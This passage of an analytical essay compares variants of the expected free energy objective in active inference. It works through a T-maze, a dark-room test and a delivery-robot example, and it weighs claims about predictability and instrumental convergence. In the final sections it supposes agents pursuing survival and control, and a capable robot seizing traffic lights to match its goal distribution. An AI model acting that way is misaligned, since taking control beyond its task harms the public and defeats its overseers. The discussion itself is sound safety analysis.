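$$\underbrace{D_{KL}\big[q(o|a)\,\|\,p_C(o)\big]}_{\text{risk over observations}} + \text{ambiguity} \;\le\; \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[q(s|a)\,\|\,p_C(s)\big]}_{\text{risk over states}} + \text{ambiguity}$$

The left side is another form of the maze agent's formula. The right side also has a second form, which favours plans that could lead to a wide variety of states. The four formulas therefore have only two different values.

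#### Preferences that the formulas rule out

The inequality holds only if the agent's preferences over observations match its preferences over states:

$$p_C(o) = \sum_s p(o|s)\,p_C(s)$$

This restricts the preferences a designer can specify. In essence, Champion and colleagues give the example of a cue that correctly indicates whether food is on the left or right 60% of the time, and a designer who wants the cue to read "left" 80% of the time. To match that preference, the food would have to be on the left with probability 2 and on the right with probability −1, which is impossible. The cue would read "left" 60% of the time if the food were always on the left and 40% if it were always on the right, so the designer can only specify a preference between 40% and 60%.

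They stress that agents with only one kind of preference can work perfectly well. Problems arise when a designer uses both kinds, or swaps one formula for another and expects the same agent. The formulas all agree if every state produces a unique observation, but then nothing is hidden from the agent. They found a published justification only for the version over states. The version over observations, from which they can recover all four formulas, is still justified by its intuitive appeal.

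#### Doubts about the derivation

Advocates usually justify expected free energy by saying that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to go on doing so, and will therefore choose plans that minimise free energy in the future. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) object that "free energy in the future" could mean more than one thing. They compare two candidates:

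$$\text{Free energy of the future} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(s|o) - \ln p_C(o,s)\big]$$

$$\text{Expected free energy} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(s|a) - \ln p_C(o,s)\big]$$

Here $p_C(o,s)$ is a copy of the generative model biased towards preferred observations. The first formula uses the agent's belief after the observation, and the second uses its belief before the observation. Millidge and colleagues consider the first a more natural extension of variational free energy because it remains an upper bound on expected surprise. The second, expected free energy, is normally lower than expected surprise, so minimising it does not necessarily reduce that surprise.

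Subtracting the information gain from the first formula gives the second. They conclude that the agent's curiosity is there "by construction" and doesn't follow from minimising free energy. They also say that an agent using the first formula would explore as little as possible. Whether it would depends on how the designer builds in the preferences. If the preferences apply to observations and inference is exact, as in the maze, the penalty for exploring cancels out and only expected log preference remains.

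Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which measures how far the agent's whole prediction diverges from the biased model. It keeps the information gain and adds a reward for unpredictable observations. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) uses this objective, so active inference agents already differ in the rules they follow.

#### Four formulas in the maze

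Mazzaglia and colleagues say that the imperative is the same across versions of expected free energy. Champion and colleagues leave open whether minimising risk over states changes behaviour, but it does in the maze.

To use the version over states, we first convert the agent's preferences. The agent can find food in two states, in the left arm or in the right, so each state gets half of food's preferred probability. The same applies to shocks. Each of the two states at the cue corresponds to one reading and keeps that reading's full probability. The halving therefore adds $\ln 2$ to each arm's score, while the cue's score doesn't change.

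The table shows how mild the shock has to be before the agent enters an arm without reading the cue, with food still at +2:

| Formula | Enters an arm first if the shock's log preference is above | First move at −2.3 | First move at −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain and preferences over observations | −2.65 | Arm | Arm |
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | −1.26 | Cue | Cue |
| Free energy of the expected future | −2 | Cue | Arm |
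| Free energy of the future | −2 | Cue | Arm |

Someone who knows all four tables but assumes the wrong formula will therefore mispredict what some agents do. The threshold also depends on the conversion. If a designer enters +2, −2.3 and 0 in a table of preferences over states without converting them, that version's threshold goes back to −2.65.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) adds "epistemic priors" to the generative model, which make informative plans more probable from the start. Minimising ordinary variational free energy then gives expected free energy plus a complexity term. This answers the complaint that the two quantities are unrelated, but the designer still has to choose the priors that produce this result, and other priors would produce a different rule for choosing plans.

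#### A maze in which the options tie

Even people who agree on the formula can easily predict the wrong behaviour if they don't do the arithmetic. Da Costa and colleagues describe a T-maze in which one arm pays $1,000 per time step, the other costs $1,000 per time step, and a cue reveals which is which. The agent has two moves. They say an active inference agent reads the cue because going to an arm is riskier, whereas an agent that maximises reward plus information gain may gamble on an arm. They present this aversion to large losses as a general advantage, for example in robots that assist surgeons.

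The paper's formula seems to give a tie. Before the agent knows where the money is, an arm has an average log preference of $(1000 - 1000)/2 = 0$, the same as the cue. The agent is equally uncertain about the state in both places, and neither place has any ambiguity. Planning both moves doesn't break the tie, because the cue leads to a certain $1,000 and an arm leads to either $2,000 or nothing, which also averages $1,000.

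Expected free energy averages log preferences, so a large gain and an equally large loss cancel out. A designer who wants a cautious agent has to give the loss more weight than the gain. Da Costa and colleagues make the same adjustment to the reward-maximising agents by raising the loss to $1,001, but object that the number is arbitrary.

### What curiosity adds

Keep the maze agent's own formula and call the shock's log preference $c$. The agent enters an arm first if

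$$-1 - \tfrac{c}{2} - 0.693 < -0.368$$

which means that $c$ is above −2.65. Without the information-gain term, the condition is $-1 - c/2 < 0$, so the limit is −2.

Between these limits, curiosity makes the agent risk a shock. If the shock has a log preference of −2.3, an arm has an expected log preference of −0.15, which is worse than the cue's 0. But an arm also provides 0.325 nats more information than the cue, so it scores −0.543 against the cue's −0.368. The agent chooses the lower score and takes an even chance of a shock. An observer who thinks the agent only seeks reward would expect it to read the cue, as would one who knows it is curious but assumes that curious agents read cues.

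The range of shock values for which curiosity changes the first move depends on how strong the preferences are overall. If a designer multiplies every log preference by ten, curiosity changes that move only when the shock value before scaling was between −2.07 and −2.

The agent's planning horizon matters even more. If entering an arm ends the trial, an agent that plans two steps ahead and takes account of what the cue will show reads the cue first, as long as it prefers food to the shock, however slightly. Reading the cue carries no penalty, and the agent can still enter an arm afterwards. Da Costa and colleagues count the horizon as part of the world model, so this doesn't contradict them, but the horizon isn't in any of the four tables.

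An observer also has to know how the agent plans. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out that the standard score rates fixed sequences of actions, such as "read the cue, then go left," and doesn't represent how later actions depend on what the agent sees, as in "read the cue, then go where it points."

### Random choices

The maze agent always takes the lowest score, but some agents draw their plans at random, as in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024). Such an agent is hardest to predict when its options have similar scores. With the shock back at −4, the cue beats each arm by 0.675 nats, and there are two arms:

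| Precision | Reads the cue first | Then enters the arm it points to | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.99 | Above 0.999 | 0.99 |

At precision 1, an observer who knows every number in the agent except the random seed can predict its first two moves correctly only 41% of the time. They can forecast frequencies very well, though. In 1,000 trials, the agent should read the cue first 496 times, give or take 30. That could be enough for an insurer with a thousand robots, but someone facing a single robot still can't reliably predict what it will do.

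Randomness also removes the guarantee that the agent never enters an arm while less than 90% confident. At precision 1, the agent enters an arm below that confidence level at the start of half its trials.

### A model that changes during use

The threshold also depends on how reliable the agent believes the cue to be. If it believes the reliability is $r$, it enters an arm first when $c$ is above $-2 - 2H(r)$, where $H(r)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the cue. Trusting the cue less raises $H(r)$ and lowers the threshold, so the agent enters an arm first at lower values of $c$.

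Suppose the shock is at −3 and the agent starts with a tally of nine correct readings and one wrong one. The limit is −2.65, so the agent reads the cue. After two wrong readings in a row, the tally is nine correct out of twelve and the limit is −3.12, so on the next trial the agent goes straight into an arm.

An auditor can replay such a change from a complete log. But forecasting next week's behaviour requires forecasting next week's observations, which takes a good model of both the world and the agent.

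*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) uses a score that also rewards learning about the model's parameters. Under such a score, two agents with the same estimate of the cue's reliability could behave differently because one has seen ten readings and the other a thousand.

### Comparison with a reward-maximising agent

An observer might find it easier to predict an active inference agent by treating it as an ideal reward-seeker. Ran Wei, a researcher at VERSES, studied how far the two differ. In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) compares three ways of planning when the agent can't see the state directly:

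- The Bayes-optimal planner maximises expected reward and takes account of how future observations will improve its later choices. It seeks information only when the information will pay off.
- The naive planner uses observations when they arrive, but plans as if it will never get another.
- The active inference planner is like the naive one, but gets a bonus for expected information gain.

Wei proves an upper limit on how much reward the active inference planner loses compared with the optimal one:

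$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\epsilon_\pi}{1-\beta} + \frac{(K+1)\,\beta R_{\max}}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\epsilon_{IG} - \frac{K+1}{1-\beta}\,\epsilon_{IG}$$

Here $\beta$ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The term $\epsilon_{IG}$ is the average information gain along the optimal planner's path, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how much worse the other planner's actions are, and $K$ limits how much more often that planner visits any situation. The naive planner has the same limit without the last term, so Wei concludes that the information bonus closes part of the gap.

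The bonus closes only a small part of the gap when the agent plans far ahead. If $R_{\max}$ is 1, the last term cancels 11% of the middle term when $\beta$ is 0.9, and only 1% when $\beta$ is 0.99. A smaller upper bound on the loss doesn't prove a smaller loss, because both planners may do much better than their bounds.

The proof also assumes that every action yields at least 2 nats of information. The maze has one yes-or-no unknown, so no action there can yield more than 0.693 nats. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and warns that an agent with weak preferences may be distracted by information.

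A window in the maze that shows one of 16 equally likely patterns, with the pattern changing at every step, would be enough to create such a distraction. The pattern is a hidden state that affects nothing else. Looking at it brings $\ln 16 = 2.77$ nats each time and so scores −2.77, while entering the left arm after the cue reads "left" scores −1.725, so the agent keeps looking at the window and never eats. Doubling every log preference would send it to the food.

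*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes expected free energy as a basis for optimal behaviour in two senses, making decisions and designing experiments. The two senses conflict at the window, and only the size of the numbers in C determines which one prevails. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* shows that when preferences completely outweigh information, the standard agent maximises reward one step ahead but no further, while an agent that plans around future observations maximises it over any finite number of steps.

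### The dark room problem

A long-standing objection to the free-energy principle is that an agent trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected happens, and stay there, but animals mostly don't do this.

One reply is that an animal expects to be fed and warm, so staying in a dark room soon becomes surprising. Kulveit's point about body temperature is a version of this. Another reply is that a curious agent leaves the room to learn about the world.

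We can test both by adding a dark corner to the maze, where the only possible observation is "dark", with a log preference of 0. Lower scores are better:

| What the agent minimises | Dark corner | Cue | Either arm | First move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability of its next observation | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | Dark corner |
| Expected free energy, with no preferences | 0 | −0.368 | −0.693 | An arm |
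| Expected free energy, with food at +2 and a shock at −4 | 0 | −0.368 | 0.307 | Cue |

The objection holds for the first agent but not the other two. However, curiosity draws an agent out of the corner only while it has something to learn. Once the agent without preferences knows where everything is, all its options score 0, so staying in the dark is as good as any other option. The reply also relies on the information-gain term, which Millidge and colleagues think someone has to add.

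An agent's preferences give a more lasting basis for predicting what it will do, but the prediction depends on their values. If the log preference for "dark" is above 0.368, the maze agent goes to the corner first. Anyone can check that number in an artificial agent, but in an animal we would have to infer it from behavior. We can explain why a mole stays in the dark and a swallow doesn't by saying that each seeks what it expects, but we couldn't have used that explanation to predict which animal would do which.

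### Seeking power or matching acceptable outcomes

Instrumental convergence, a common concern about advanced AI, is the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as resources, information and their own survival. Some advocates of active inference say the theory formalises this idea. An agent that minimises expected free energy over an indefinite future would do better if it survived, predicted further ahead and controlled more of its surroundings.

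The maze suggests that an agent's predictability comes mostly from planning. If both arms were locked and one key at the junction opened either, an agent planning two steps ahead would take the key whether it wanted food or a shock, and so would an ordinary reward maximiser. The maze agent plans one step ahead, so it would have no reason to pick up a key that it neither prefers nor learns from.

Instrumental convergence is also a claim about most goals, whereas expected free energy scores plans for one set of preferences at a time. Formalising the claim would require a proof that agents with most possible preference tables (C) adopt the same means. Unlike a reward maximiser, which seeks information only when it is useful, an active inference agent values information for its own sake, so it may seek more than its goals require.

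Other advocates draw a reassuring conclusion from the same theory. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts agents that maximise expected utility with "active predictors", whose goal is a probability distribution over observations. A designer could record what competent people do and how it turns out, and use that record as the goal distribution. The agent would then try to match an acceptable range of outcomes, and would have no reason to maximise a single number. Wei shows that expected free energy reduces to this kind of matching when no states are hidden.

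Suppose a delivery company's human drivers arrive on time in 90% of trips, arrive late in 9.9% and have a collision in 0.1%. A matching robot picks the plan whose outcomes diverge least from this record. A maximising robot treats the logarithms of the same probabilities as rewards:

| Plan | On time / late / collision (%) | Divergence (lower is better) | Expected reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
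| Like the drivers | 90 / 9.9 / 0.1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Slow | 85 / 15 / 0 | 0.014 | −0.44 |
| Fast | 98 / 1 / 1 | 0.084 | −0.20 |
| Flawless | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.105 | −0.11 |

The advocates are right if the robot has to choose between the slow and fast plans. The matching robot drives slowly and has no collisions, while the maximising robot drives fast and has ten times as many collisions as the drivers. But if the choice is between the fast and flawless plans, the maximising robot picks the flawless plan and the matching robot picks the fast one, because never being late is even further from the record than having too many collisions.

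A designer could make collisions and late arrivals much less probable in the record. But the more sharply the preferences favour one outcome, the more the matching robot behaves like a maximiser. Strong preferences also keep an active inference agent from being distracted by information, so the aim of avoiding distraction conflicts with the aim of avoiding maximiser-like behaviour.

Matching doesn't prevent the robot from seeking power, either. A very capable robot might take control of the traffic lights to reproduce the drivers' arrival times more exactly. The goal distribution would discourage this only if it covered traffic lights as well as arrival times, and nobody can list everything that human drivers don't interfere with.

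### One known agent and all free-energy minimisers

Anyone who has an agent's tables, formula, horizon, precision and learning rule, and who knows what it will observe, can predict its behaviour as far as chance allows. The same is true of any program, because one can run a copy on the same inputs. Some of a small active inference agent's behaviour can also be predicted without running it. For example, an observer can use the limit of −2.65 to predict the first move of all maze agents that differ only in the strength of their preference against shocks.

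Advocates sometimes suggest that the theory predicts much more than this. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls expected free energy "a fairly universal objective function". Da Costa and colleagues derive it from physics, assuming that a detailed enough description of the environment determines what the agent observes and does. Wei notes that it is not yet known whether real environments satisfy this kind of assumption.

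The derivation has another problem as a tool for prediction. Da Costa and colleagues define an agent's preferences as the probabilities of what will happen to it, averaged over the actions it might take, so we need to know how likely each action is before we can calculate those preferences.

Suppose a rat turns left in 70% of trials, and left and right turns cannot lead to the same outcome. The outcomes of turning left then have a total preferred probability of 0.7. The expected free energy of turning left is $-\ln 0.7$, and the theory predicts that the rat will turn left 70% of the time. The theory would fit a rat that turned left in 20% of trials equally well.

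A designer avoids this circle by writing the preferences down before the agent acts, so that predictions based on them can turn out wrong. Nobody can yet reliably do the equivalent for agents that acquire their goals in training. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Knowing that an agent minimises expected free energy doesn't provide such a theory because, according to Da Costa and colleagues, any reinforcement-learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit set of preferences.
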